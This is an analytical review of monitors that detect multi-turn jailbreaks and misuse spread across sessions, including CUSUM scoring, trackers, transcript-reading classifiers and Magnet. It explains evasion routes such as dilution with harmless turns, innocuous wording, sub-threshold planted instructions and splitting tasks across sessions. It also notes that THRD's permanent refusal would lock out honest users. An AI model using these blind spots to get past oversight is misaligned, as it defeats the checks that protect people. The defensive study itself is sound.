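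The other drawback is that ordinary turns dilute the score. If the six-turn session has a seventh turn that matches nothing, the share falls to 6/7 and the total to 0.69, just under the threshold. When all the matches belong to a category with a weight of 0.3, at least eight in nine turns must match for the total to reach 0.7. Dilution accounts for the 54 attacks the rule missed in Corll's test. In 39 of them, all the matches belonged to one low-weight category and some turns matched nothing. The other 15 opened with harmless turns.

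An attacker can lower the share of matching messages by chatting about other things in between. Counting the matches avoids this weakness, but a harmless user will also produce a few matches in a long enough conversation. The share protects that user because their many other messages keep it low.

### What the test on 10,654 conversations measured

The rule's recall of 90.8% was measured on mostly synthetic attacks. Corll found no public collection of real multi-turn attacks of this kind and wrote nine by hand. A program assembled the other 579 from suspicious sentences in an existing dataset, chosen from four of the categories the detector looks for. The test therefore shows that the formula combines matches sensibly when they occur, but it provides little evidence of how often real attackers use phrases the detector would match.

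The harmless conversations used to measure the 1.2% false-positive rate were more realistic, since nearly all were real chats with ChatGPT. The false alarms came from content such as role-play and creative writing. But Corll kept only chats in which every turn was already labeled non-toxic, so the false-positive rate on unfiltered traffic could be higher.

Corll also varied the persistence factor, which is 0.45 in the final formula. Between 0.375 and 0.400, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. The jump, which Corll calls a phase transition, follows from the chosen weights and is not evidence of how attackers behave. Two categories have a weight of 0.3, so a conversation that matches one of them on every turn scores 0.3 plus the persistence factor. With a factor of 0.375 the total is 0.675, and with 0.400 it reaches the threshold of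 0.7. About 73 synthetic attacks crossed the threshold between the two settings. If those categories had a weight of 0.25, the same jump would occur at 0.45.

Corll says the tuning and the final test used separate conversations. Yet the chart of the tuning results lists the same number of attacks (588) and harmless conversations (10,066) as the final test, and it gives the same results for the chosen setting. If the two sets were the same, the reported performance is optimistic, but probably only slightly, since the results change little between settings of 0.40 and 0.50.

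### Adding only what exceeds the normal level

CUSUM dates from 1954 and also comes from factory inspection. It compares each reading with the normal level and adds up the differences. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply it to conversations in four steps:

1. Convert the turn's risk score r to log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)).
2. Subtract the average log-odds of turns in harmless conversations.
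3. Add the difference to the running total, and if the result is negative, set the total to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total reaches the alarm level.

A normal score of 0.05 has log-odds of −2.94, and a score of 0.3 has log-odds of −0.85, which is 2.10 higher. In the six-turn example, the running total after each turn is 2.10, 4.19, 6.29, 8.39, 10.49 and 12.58, so a monitor with an alarm level of 8 triggers at turn 4.

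Adding the logarithms of odds is the same as multiplying the odds. The odds for a score of 0.3 are about eight times the odds for 0.05, so four such turns multiply the odds by about 4,400. An alarm level of 8 corresponds to a factor of about 3,000. The total would measure the evidence fairly if the scores were accurate probabilities and each turn were independent of the others. Six questions about one subject are not independent, because whatever made the first look slightly suspicious probably affects the rest, so the total exaggerates the evidence.

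The floor at zero stops a user from using harmless turns to offset later risky ones. Without it, 50 turns that score 0.01 would bring the total to about −83, and it would take about 40 turns at 0.3 to return to zero. With the floor, the monitor acts by the fourth such turn, whatever came before.

Ordinary turns dilute CUSUM less than they dilute a share. A turn at the normal level leaves the total unchanged, so the six suspicious turns reach the alarm level even with 100 normal ones in between. Turns below the normal level do reduce the total, and on a log-odds scale the reduction can be large. A turn that scores 0.0001 subtracts 6.3, which cancels three turns at 0.3. An operator can limit this by raising every score below some minimum, such as 0.01, to that minimum. Yan and colleagues set the minimum at one in a million, which is too low to make much difference.

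### The missing allowance

Yan and colleagues subtract only the normal level. The textbook chapter recommends also subtracting an allowance, generally half the drift that the operator wants to catch. Without the allowance, a harmless conversation's total has no tendency to return to zero. It wanders up and down, and because the floor limits how far it can fall, it eventually reaches any alarm level.

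Suppose the log-odds of harmless turns vary independently around the normal level with a standard deviation of 1. With an alarm level of 8 and no allowance, a standard approximation gives a false alarm about every 80 turns. With an alarm level of 4 and an allowance of 1.05, half of the 2.10 in the example, it gives more than 20,000 turns between false alarms. Both versions raise the alarm at turn 4 of the six-turn example.

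SafeDream's tests would barely show this problem because the conversations were short, averaging about five turns in the largest benchmark and nine in another. The false-positive rate could be much higher for someone who works with an assistant all afternoon.

### How SafeDream performed

Before each reply, SafeDream computes a risk score from the whole conversation so far, not from the latest message alone. A language model with 7 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B) processes the conversation, and SafeDream reduces the model's internal activity at one layer to 69 numbers related to safety. It turns these numbers into the risk score, and CUSUM adds up the scores.

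SafeDream can also raise an alarm before the total reaches the alarm level. When the total gets fairly close, a small second model simulates sixteen three-turn continuations of the conversation, eight with messages drawn from attacks and eight with messages drawn from harmless chats. If the attack messages would raise the total much more than the harmless ones, SafeDream raises the alarm at once.

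Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on three collections of attacks. Its AUROC was 0.908 to 0.915, with a recall of 89% to 92% and a false-positive rate of 6.6% to 8.0%. On average, it raised the alarm 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model's first harmful reply. Five safety classifiers that judged each turn separately had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 and, on average, raised the alarm after the harmful reply. The strongest competitor, a version of the model retrained to resist attacks, had an AUROC of 0.847 to 0.895. Its false-positive rate was lower than SafeDream's, at 4.2% to 5.9%, but it gave about half a turn's warning at most.

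GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations in these tests, matching each to an attack on the same topic with a similar number of turns. This prevents a detector from succeeding by topic alone, but differences in writing style may remain because GPT-4o wrote only the harmless side. Yan and colleagues also replaced any harmless conversation in which a classifier flagged a turn. Some real harmless conversations look harmful, so real ones are harder to classify correctly.

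Removing only CUSUM raised the false-positive rate on the largest benchmark from 7.9% to 13.8%, but it also raised recall from 88.7% to 93.8% and lengthened the average warning from 1.11 to 1.49 turns. Lowering the alarm threshold would have a similar effect. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, both results fit the same pair of curves, which would mean that CUSUM made the detector stricter without making it more accurate. That assumption is rough, since it implies an AUROC of 0.97, while Yan and colleagues measured 0.908. A proper comparison would set both versions to the same false-positive rate.

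### A score that combines three judgments

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, add up judgments made by a language model, with no extra training. At each turn, the model rates the current request from 1 to 5. It also gives two yes-or-no verdicts, one on whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent and the other on whether its own latest reply might help someone do harm. Both verdicts count toward the next turn's score:

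F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · H

R is the rating of the current request, and H combines the two verdicts from the previous turn. The factor in front of H is 1 for a request rated 1, one half for a request rated 3 and zero for a request rated 5, so history matters most when the current request looks innocent. If the score has not fallen over three turns, THRD adds a penalty. THRD answers normally when the score is 2.0 or lower, answers with restrictions when it is between 2.0 and 3.5, and refuses when it is above 3.5. After one such refusal, it refuses every later request in the session.

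Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small models against two automated attack methods that adapt to the model's replies. THRD reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 73% to 100% without a defense to between 0.2% and 4.0%. They then removed parts of THRD and repeated one test on the model Llama 3 8B.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 1.6% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.2% |
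| Without the verdict on replies | 17.1% |
| Without the rating of the current request | 25.4% |
| Without the verdict on the conversation | 26.1% |
| Without either verdict | 33.3% |
| No defense | 86.7% |

Both memory and the check on the current turn clearly contribute, but the exact formula seems to matter much less. Ma and colleagues tried seven ways of combining the three judgments, and fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded with any of them. However, they made this comparison using the easier of the two attack methods. One defense that judged each turn alone had already held that method's success rate to about 3%, which left little room for the formulas to differ.

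On the harder attack method, THRD first refused at the second turn or later in 82% of cases on one model and 71% on the other. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that a defense needs memory. The removal tests are better evidence, because an attacker's second message may be more harmful than the first, so a defense that checks each message separately could also catch it.

The tests provide much less evidence about honest users. With THRD, one model refused 12.4% and the other 18.8% of a set of harmless questions that sound suspicious, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Both rates were about three percentage points higher than without THRD. Each question was asked on its own, so the test never involved the conversation history, the penalty or the permanent refusal. The penalty, as defined, applies even when three scores are equal, so a conversation that stays at the lowest rating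 would also incur it. If an honest user has a 1% chance of a refusal on each turn, permanent refusal would lock out 18% of such users before the end of a 20-turn session.

THRD is also much slower than Corll's rule, which takes microseconds. THRD's checks took about 15 seconds per turn on one model and 22 on the other, with most of that time spent rereading the conversation.

### Weak signals and absent ones

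Adding up scores helps when each harmful turn looks slightly worse than a harmless one. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed, and harmful turns score half a standard deviation higher on average. A single turn then gives an AUROC of 0.64, the sum of six turns gives 0.81, and the sum of 20 gives 0.94. The AUROC rises because the difference between the two groups' average sums grows in proportion to the number of turns, while the random variation grows only with its square root.

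If harmful and harmless turns have the same distribution of scores, the AUROC is 0.5 for one turn and still 0.5 for 20. No formula for combining the scores can change this, because its results will have the same distribution for both groups. The exception is when scores follow a different pattern over time in each group, for example if they rise steadily in attacks but not in harmless sessions.

In a follow-up study, *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026), Corll tested this limit on software agents. The attacks were instructions planted in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or a file. Corll inserted about four weak instructions into the record of each attacked task, all scoring below the detector's threshold of 0.50, and put the same number of harmless insertions into other records for comparison. Corll then measured how much the insertions raised a CUSUM total that counted only scores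 above the normal level of about 0.43.

When the agent worked with code repositories, some planted instructions scored above the normal level, and the total rose more for attacks than for harmless insertions in 17 of 24 comparisons (an AUROC of 0.71). When the agent handled files and downloads, however, the detector scored attacks and harmless actions alike. The planted instructions added zero to the total in all three attacks, and the AUROC was 0.17. No other choice of normal level distinguished the attacks from the harmless insertions.

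The first group has only four attacks, from three separate tasks, and the second has only three, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The arithmetic does explain why it occurs. With a normal level of 0.43, an instruction that scores 0.48 adds 0.05 to the total, while any number of instructions that score 0.42 add nothing. Only scores between 0.43 and 0.50 are low enough to pass the gate and high enough to add to the total.

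Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, also found that CUSUM over per-turn scores flagged 12.1% of successful multi-turn attacks and 15.1% of the conversations that did not end in a jailbreak, because the attackers' turns showed no upward trend. Weighting several signals doesn't necessarily help either. Mishra and colleagues got an AUROC of only about 0.60 from a fixed weighted sum of three measures of the whole conversation, while models that read the full transcript scored close to 1.0.

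Aggregation also amplifies signals unrelated to harm. Suppose a nurse asks about medicines all day and the detector scores each question 0.15 because of the subject. With a normal score of 0.05 and an alarm level of 8, CUSUM raises an alarm at the seventh question. Similarly, in Corll's follow-up, the CUSUM total at one setting mainly picked out records that were long or already had high scores before the insertions, which made it appear to separate attacks from harmless records very well (AUROC 0.89).

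Whether a signal is absent depends on the detector as well as on the conversation. Corll's original rule caught none of the attacks in two collections written in innocuous language, and Corll left both out of the reported results. The messages matched no patterns, so nearly every turn scored zero and the rule had almost nothing to add up. One of these collections, SafeMTData, is also among the three that Yan and colleagues used. SafeDream caught about 90% of the attacks in SafeMTData, at a false-positive rate of 8.0%. CUSUM can't explain that difference, since it would also have had almost nothing to add up if it had received Corll's scores. SafeDream's scores came from a model that had processed the whole conversation, which showed signs of an attack even though no message contained a suspicious phrase.

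The padlock example is even harder to detect, because each trivia question gets a normal score and CUSUM stays near zero. To catch the player, a monitor would need information about the padlock and a record of the digits already revealed.

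## Monitors that read the whole conversation

Some monitors assess the conversation as a whole instead of adding up scores for single messages. Researchers have built two main kinds. One is a tracker, a small model that measures a few features of each turn and updates a compact memory. The other is a language model that reads the full transcript and gives a verdict.

A tracker can do roughly the same amount of work at every turn. A language model that rereads the conversation after each turn processes 36 turns' worth of text in an 8-turn session and 5,050 in a 100-turn session, although saving its intermediate results avoids most of the repetition. With such a model, nobody has to decide in advance which features matter, and a provider that can afford one may not need to accumulate risk explicitly.

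### Drift, disclosure and compliance

Mishra and colleagues built a monitor that computes three signals after each turn. Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its starting point. A text encoder turns the user's stated aim into a list of numbers, e₀, and does the same for a summary of the conversation at turn t, eₜ. Texts with similar meanings give lists that point in similar directions, so the signal is

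drift = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

It equals 0 when the directions match and 2 when they are opposite. Harmless conversations drift too, for example when someone finishes a cover letter and asks for a dinner recipe.

Disclosure measures how much the assistant has revealed about each person, organization or place. For a person, the monitor tracks attributes such as name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each one revealed adds between 0.05 (public) and 0.35 (restricted) to that person's total, w. If a is the share of the person's attributes revealed so far, and w_max is the total for a complete profile, then

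disclosure = Σ(w · a²) / Σ w_max

where both sums cover everyone and everything mentioned. Suppose a person has six attributes worth 0.10 each. Revealing three gives a disclosure of 0.125, revealing five gives 0.58 and revealing all six gives 1. Squaring a makes the last few facts count most.

The formula has two weaknesses. It counts attributes regardless of how rare they are, so the three facts that single out the left-handed beekeeping teacher would score no higher than three facts shared by thousands of people. The score can also fall when the assistant reveals more. After a complete profile of one person, a single fact about a second person lowers the score from 1 to 0.50.

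Compliance measures whether the assistant is refusing less often. The monitor marks each reply 1 if it contains a refusal or a hedge and 0 if not, fits a straight line through the last six marks, and reverses the sign of the slope to get the signal. Three refusals followed by three compliant replies give a slope of −0.26 and a signal of 0.26. Mishra and colleagues at one point define the marks in reverse, which would make the signal fall as refusals declined. An assistant that never refuses gives a flat line, so this signal provides no evidence against a user who asks only for acceptable parts.

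Mishra and colleagues' fixed weighted sum rescales the signals to run from 0 to 1 and gives them weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20.

### A tracker for eight-turn sessions

The trained alternative, CRA-Net, is a recurrent neural network, so it carries a list of numbers from turn to turn and updates it with each new input. At every turn it receives the three signals along with the length of the reply, the turn number, the number of newly mentioned names, a refusal score and the score from an ordinary per-turn filter. It has only about 52,000 adjustable parameters.

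Mishra and colleagues tested both versions using 1,200 artificial eight-turn sessions. Half were harmful, divided equally among three types: split requests, repeated pressure on the model, and gathering facts about a person. The other half were harmless sessions with the same topics and length. The researchers trained the tracker on 720 sessions and used another 240 to set a threshold that caught 90% of attacks. These results come from the last 240.

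| Detector | AUROC | Benign twins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift alone | 0.55 | 67% |
| Fixed weighted sum | 0.60 | 67% |
| Small network that ignores the order of turns | 0.79 | 61% |
| Trained tracker | 0.99 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the transcript | 1.00 | 0% |

The tracker flagged one of 120 benign twins, while the fixed sum flagged 80. On these sessions, a small language model that was already old in 2026 performed the whole task without signals, training examples or an aggregation rule.

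### Why the fixed sum scored 0.60

The fixed sum scored 0.60 overall, but its results differed widely by attack type. Its AUROC was 0.99 for split requests and 1.00 for repeated pressure, but 0.16 for gathering facts, where it usually scored the harmless session higher. Mishra and colleagues attribute the 0.16 to how they wrote the twins. The harmless sessions discuss famous people such as Marie Curie, while the harmful ones discuss invented people. The name-detection software found more names in the harmless sessions, which raised disclosure where it should have stayed low.

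Drift alone scored 0.00 on the same type. Every harmful session drifted less than every benign twin, so a detector that reversed the score would have been perfect. A trained tracker can learn accidental differences like this one. A version without the disclosure and compliance signals still ranked all the test sessions perfectly. The 0.99 therefore shows that a small network can tell these generated classes apart, but it is weak evidence that the three signals measure accumulating risk.

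The training labels may have made this worse. Mishra and colleagues labeled every turn in a harmful session as harmful and gave later turns more weight. This rewards the tracker for finding early warning signs, but also for finding quirks in the data if the early turns of an attack are no different from harmless ones.

### Paraphrases and unfamiliar attacks

The generator built the sessions from 75 templates, and one user message appeared 200 times. To test whether the tracker depended on this wording, Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each template, then retrained and retested the tracker on the more varied sessions. Its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.83, and for split requests it fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The tracker also flagged 42.5% of benign twins.

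A variant trained with an added penalty did better. The penalty applied when the tracker's memory contained information about the type of attack in a session, to discourage the tracker from learning features specific to one type. This variant scored 0.92 on both the original and the paraphrased sessions, and Mishra and colleagues recommend it for that stability. But a plain version without any such penalties rose from 0.88 on the original sessions to 0.93 on the paraphrased ones. With only 240 test sessions, and some scores rising while others fell, it is uncertain which variant is best.

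Detecting an attack type that the tracker has never seen is harder. To test this, Mishra and colleagues added two more types, trained the tracker on four of the five, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each type. The recommended variant's average AUROC was 0.65, though the test somewhat favored this variant because they adjusted the strength of the penalty after seeing how it affected the results. Its AUROC by attack type ranged from 1.00 for repeated pressure to 0.26 for split requests.

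Two small safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, read the full transcripts of the same five types and scored 0.996 and 0.992. Neither was trained on the benchmark, so all five types were new to them. This result is the study's strongest argument for a monitor that reads the text.

Mishra and colleagues' main recommendation for deployment is harder to accept. They report that at a threshold of 0.492 the tracker caught every attack in the five-type test and flagged none of 1,000 real user-shared chats from ShareGPT. At 0.476 it caught 90% of the attacks and flagged all 1,000 chats. Raising a threshold can't catch more of the same attacks, so at least one figure must be wrong (the 90% may be a target rather than a measurement). And if every harmless chat scores within 0.016 of the threshold, a slight change in users' habits could cause many false alarms.

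### When counting turns is enough

A flawed test can make a poor detector look excellent, and an older collection called CoSafe is an example. In the version that Mishra and colleagues used, all 750 gradual attacks have three user messages and all 1,050 comparison cases have one, so counting messages separates the two groups perfectly. The fixed weighted sum scored 0.9999, largely because a conversation with one message cannot drift.

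GPT-4o-mini's AUROC of 0.66 on CoSafe may understate its performance, because many of the one-message cases are direct requests for harmful help, which a good judge should also flag. When Mishra and colleagues replaced those cases with 132 harmless ShareGPT chats of three messages each, the fixed sum's AUROC fell to 0.08, because real people change the subject more than these attackers did.

They then tested whether a tracker trained only on artificial sessions would work on messages written by other people. They used the same 750 attacks, which they describe as human-written, and 222 three-message ShareGPT chats.

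| Detector | AUROC on human-written attacks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.997 |
| Tracker, recommended variant | 0.93 |
| Tracker, original version | 0.92 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 |
| Fixed weighted sum | 0.06 |

Both trackers ranked the conversations well, considering they had never seen such material. But the original version, using the threshold chosen on artificial sessions, caught only 21% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Llama Guard 3 fell from almost perfect to mediocre, so a high score on templates can mislead buyers of transcript-reading monitors too.

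The attacks in this comparison still come from one source and the harmless chats from another, so a detector could do well by recognizing differences in style. Mishra and colleagues also report that Qwen3Guard flagged every harmless chat at 90% recall. That can't be true of a detector with an AUROC of 0.997, because a detector that flags every harmless chat at that recall can have an AUROC of at most 0.95.

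### DeepContext

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker from the security company Highflame that learns its own signals instead of relying on hand-picked ones. A fine-tuned language encoder converts each user message into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network combines these lists into a memory of 2,048 numbers. The final classifier receives both the memory and the current message, so that a blatant request still stands out after a long harmless conversation.

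The researchers trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious, and tested it on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. It caught 83% of the attacks, compared with 57% to 60% for the next-best detectors. Of the conversations it flagged, 86% were attacks, which implies about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the harmless conversations. It raised the alarm after 4.24 turns on average.

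DeepContext's lead on this test may not come from its memory. The median attack had seven turns and the median harmless conversation had four, and a recurrent network like DeepContext can easily learn to count turns. Albrethsen and colleagues did not report how well turn count alone would identify attacks. DeepContext had also trained on other examples from some of the test's sources. It beat the same competitors on single messages, where memory is useless, so better training could explain part of its lead on conversations.

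### Long conversations and real users

In the same study, four language models did no better with the full conversation than with the last five turns. Llama Guard 4 did clearly worse with the full conversation. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.42, compared with 0.51 for five turns. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that harmless text dilutes the evidence. But a five-turn window misses anything spread over more turns.

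*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) reports a tougher test of dilution. The detector calculates how a model's parameters would change if it were trained to answer a prompt with "Sure", and compares that change with the one typical of unsafe prompts. The test used 537 human-written attacks and 2,000 real chats of matching length. The detector's AUROC was 0.81 when it scored each message alone and 0.74 when it scored the whole history. On a second model, scoring the whole history worked best, but the AUROC was only 0.59.

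The same study also found that results depend heavily on which harmless chats are used in the test. A version that read three messages at a time had an AUROC of 0.98 with artificial harmless chats but 0.76 with real ones. A threshold that flagged 9% of the artificial chats flagged 91% of the real ones. The artificial chats were shorter as well as cleaner, so realism may not account for the whole difference. Mishra and colleagues' benign twins came from templates, so their near-perfect results may not hold for real chats either.

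Some detectors work better with more of the conversation history. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares one detector with and without the user's earlier messages. Including them cut its false-positive rate from 51% to 22% and the share of attacks it missed from 6.3% to 4.2%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 142 attacks and 82 harmless conversations.

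Language models seem to differ in whether they can use a long transcript. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict this. Providers therefore have to test monitors on conversations as long as the ones their customers have.

Indirect evidence also supports keeping a separate record. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three older models on 100-turn tasks, such as tracking a budget or a warehouse's stock. When the models saw the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. When they saw an up-to-date summary of the figures instead, their accuracy stayed 52 to 59 percentage points higher. However, the summary came from a program that was always right. A safety monitor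 can't count on having such a reliable summary, and newer models may cope better with the full conversation.

In short conversations, a separate tracker adds little to a capable model that reads the text. A tracker becomes useful when the conversation is long or the harm depends on an exact total. In the beekeeping example, a monitor could keep a short list of the facts already revealed, track how many people still match them, and give both to a language model with the latest message. The model would then not have to find three facts among 100 turns.

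### Constitutional Classifiers++

Reading everything with a strong model is expensive, so a provider can reserve that model for suspicious cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. A reply that uses code words can look innocent to a classifier that isn't given the prompt defining them. The replacement, an exchange classifier, checks the prompt, then checks the reply in small batches as the model writes it, with the conversation so far as context. It caught more than the earlier system but took 50% more compute to run.

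Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed in two steps. They first put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. In the final version, they replaced the smaller one with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers Claude already computes while it writes. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is weighted 55% on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

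| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and reply | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4. Its refusal rate of 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, comes from a month of real traffic in which the system scored exchanges without blocking them. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for the original system. The drop from the previous generation in the table, which refused 0.073%, is about a third. Cunningham and colleagues found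 that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the external classifiers did, so the refusals probably affect scientists more than other users.

The security gain is less certain than the cost saving. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. If the old system's rate still applied, they would have found about four on average, but there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. That calculation assumes the attempts were independent, which they were not, because testers build on what they learn.

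Reading a reply in context is also a narrower task than judging the conversation as a whole. The testers succeeded only if Claude gave forbidden answers, so the results apply to drift and disguised requests but provide little evidence about decomposition attacks. The cascade adds another limit, because an exchange that the probe classifies as harmless never reaches the stronger classifier.

The probe's training does address a problem that trackers share. A harmful reply often begins with harmless sentences, but its label covers the whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues gave most of the training weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could score a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm. Applying the same method to turns might stop a tracker from learning to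 treat an innocent opening question as suspicious.

### Delay, cost and explanations

The reported delays come from different machines, so only large differences mean much.

| Monitor | Reported delay | What a reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues' tracker | 73 ms per turn after 8 turns, 1,743 ms after 128 | A score and each signal's share of it |
| DeepContext | 19 ms per turn, or 474 ms without a graphics processor | A score |
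| Llama Guard 3 | 84 ms per 8-turn transcript | A verdict and a category of harm |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 to 3 seconds per transcript | A verdict, with written reasons if the prompt asks for them |

Mishra and colleagues' tracker is only 11 milliseconds faster than Llama Guard 3 on an eight-turn session, although they present it as the lightweight option. Its network takes a fraction of a millisecond, and almost all the time goes into computing the signals. Their program recalculates these signals from the first turn each time, which a better program could avoid.

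They also call GPT-4o-mini too expensive to deploy at moderate scale, at about $0.0003 per session, or $300 for a million sessions. Rereading an eight-turn session after every turn would multiply the text by 4.5 and raise the bill to about $1,350, which many companies would consider cheap. Delay is a better objection, since a user would notice a wait of one to three seconds before each reply. Privacy is also a better objection if the provider has to send its customers' conversations to another company.

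A monitor's explanation matters when a user appeals or a reviewer has to decide quickly. Mishra and colleagues propose a "decision certificate" that records which signals rose and when. In their example, drift contributes 0.28 to a score of 0.61, disclosure 0.22 and declining refusals 0.11. This breakdown is exact for the fixed sum, which performed far worse than the trained tracker. The trained tracker needs a separate method to estimate what influenced its score. Even an accurate explanation won't help a reviewer if the tracker has learned to treat sessions with few names as dangerous.

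Language models can give reasons in plain words. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) presents a monitor that reads the conversation and returns an explanation and advice for the assistant. The advice ranges from changing nothing, to asking about the user's intent, to refusing. Even a fluent explanation may not give the real reason for the verdict, so a reviewer should check it against the transcript.

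*SpecGuard* (2026) makes that check easier. It tests conversations against explicit rules and identifies the turn that completed a forbidden pattern, so a reviewer can go straight to that turn and decide whether the rule applies. Its AUROC was 0.96 and 0.97 on two collections of attacks, compared with 0.91 and 0.92 for SafeDream, the CUSUM-based detector.

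## Linking conversations, accounts and people

Even a monitor that reads a whole conversation keeps nothing from it when the user opens a new one. In the beekeeping example, the user could learn that the person is left-handed, teaches and keeps bees in three separate chats on different days. A monitor that covers one session would only ever have one of these facts, while one that covers the whole account would have all three and could work out that only one resident fits them.

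### Which history to count

A provider could also consider the combined history of one person's accounts, of a group, or of a person's use of several companies' chatbots. Each broader history reveals something that the narrower ones miss, but it also creates new ways to confuse innocent people with each other.

| Unit of history | What the provider has to link | What it still misses | Whom it may combine by mistake |
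|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Turns in one chat | Anything spread over two chats | Almost nobody |
| Account | Chats under one login | A person with two accounts | A family or office that shares a login |
| Person | Accounts that belong to the same person | Two people who divide the work | Strangers who share a device or network |
| Group | People who work together | A group that uses several chatbots | Classmates with the same assignment |
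| Several providers | Records held by competing companies | Models on the user's own computer | Anyone whom one of the companies has misidentified |

A login links chats to an account with near certainty, but linking accounts to a person involves guesswork unless the provider checks identities as banks do. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), a study of misuse spread over many sessions, suggests using payment methods, device fingerprints (combinations of settings that tend to identify one device) and internet addresses. These are harder to change from one account to the next than user names. However, a family may pay with one card, and a university may share a few internet addresses.

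A business customer's account may not correspond to one person, because a company that builds a product on Claude may send thousands of people's requests through it. Anthropic lets such a company attach a profile number to each request, so that requests from the same end user carry the same number. But according to Anthropic's documentation, a profile can also represent another company to which the customer resells access. One number may then cover thousands of people.

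### What an attacker gains from separate sessions

Isak and Dressman measured how much an attacker gains by starting a new session for each part of a task. They tested nine models on two harmful tasks, one involving phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords) and the other an incendiary weapon. They gave each model the parts in three ways: all in one prompt, one per turn in a single session, and one per session. In the third case, each session received any output it needed from earlier sessions, but none of their history.

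The researchers ran every combination 20 times, for 1,080 runs in all. A language model compared the combined results of each run with a checklist, and a run counted as a success if it met at least 50% of the items. The average success rate was 18.7% for one prompt, 26% over several turns and 37.4% over separate sessions. Each rate comes from about 360 runs and has a margin of error of four or five points, so the second increase is more certain than the first.

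Separate sessions produced no meaningful increase for two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that half a checklist is an arbitrary standard. An attacker who reaches it may not have anything that works.

Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts came in separate sessions, which suggests that the models were less likely to recognize the purpose. Extra attempts may also have contributed, because a simulated user in each separate session kept talking to the assistant until it completed the part, which a single prompt does not allow.

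### Magnet's list of parts

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a record of what each user has obtained:

1. Experts list the capabilities that each harmful whole requires. A capability here means a usable part, such as a piece of text or code.
2. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks every listed capability 1 if the session produced it and 0 if not.
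3. Magnet combines the marks from all of the user's sessions. A capability counts as obtained if any session produced it.
4. It flags the user when the combined record contains a set fraction of the capabilities for any one harmful whole.

Suppose the harmful whole is a profile of a private person, and the list contains town, age, job, employer, hobby and daily schedule, in that order. The first session reveals the town and employer (100100), the second reveals the town again and the job (101000), and the third reveals the schedule (000001). The combined record is 101101, or four of the six facts. If the threshold is two-thirds, Magnet flags the user after the third session. A plain sum would give five because it would count the town twice.

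Magnet ignores what the user says about the purpose of a request. A false cover story therefore doesn't help an attacker once the model has produced the part, but honest professionals also can't use their real purpose to distinguish themselves from attackers. For example, a privacy officer checking a case report would collect the same facts as a stalker. Isak and Dressman propose keeping evidence about intent as a separate signal so that an operator can decide how much weight to give it.

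### How well Magnet detects attacks

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct. F1 combines precision (P) with recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when both are high. A detector with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 18%.

Isak and Dressman tested three detectors on 336 user histories. One judged each session separately, another selected the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks and gave them to a language model, and the third was Magnet. All three used the same language model. The counts in the last two columns and Magnet's precision assume 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, a split that fits the published percentages.

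| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| 20 selected messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Linking the sessions clearly helped, since both detectors that did so caught at least 46 more attacks. Of the two, Magnet caught five more than the detector with 20 messages, a difference that could easily be chance.

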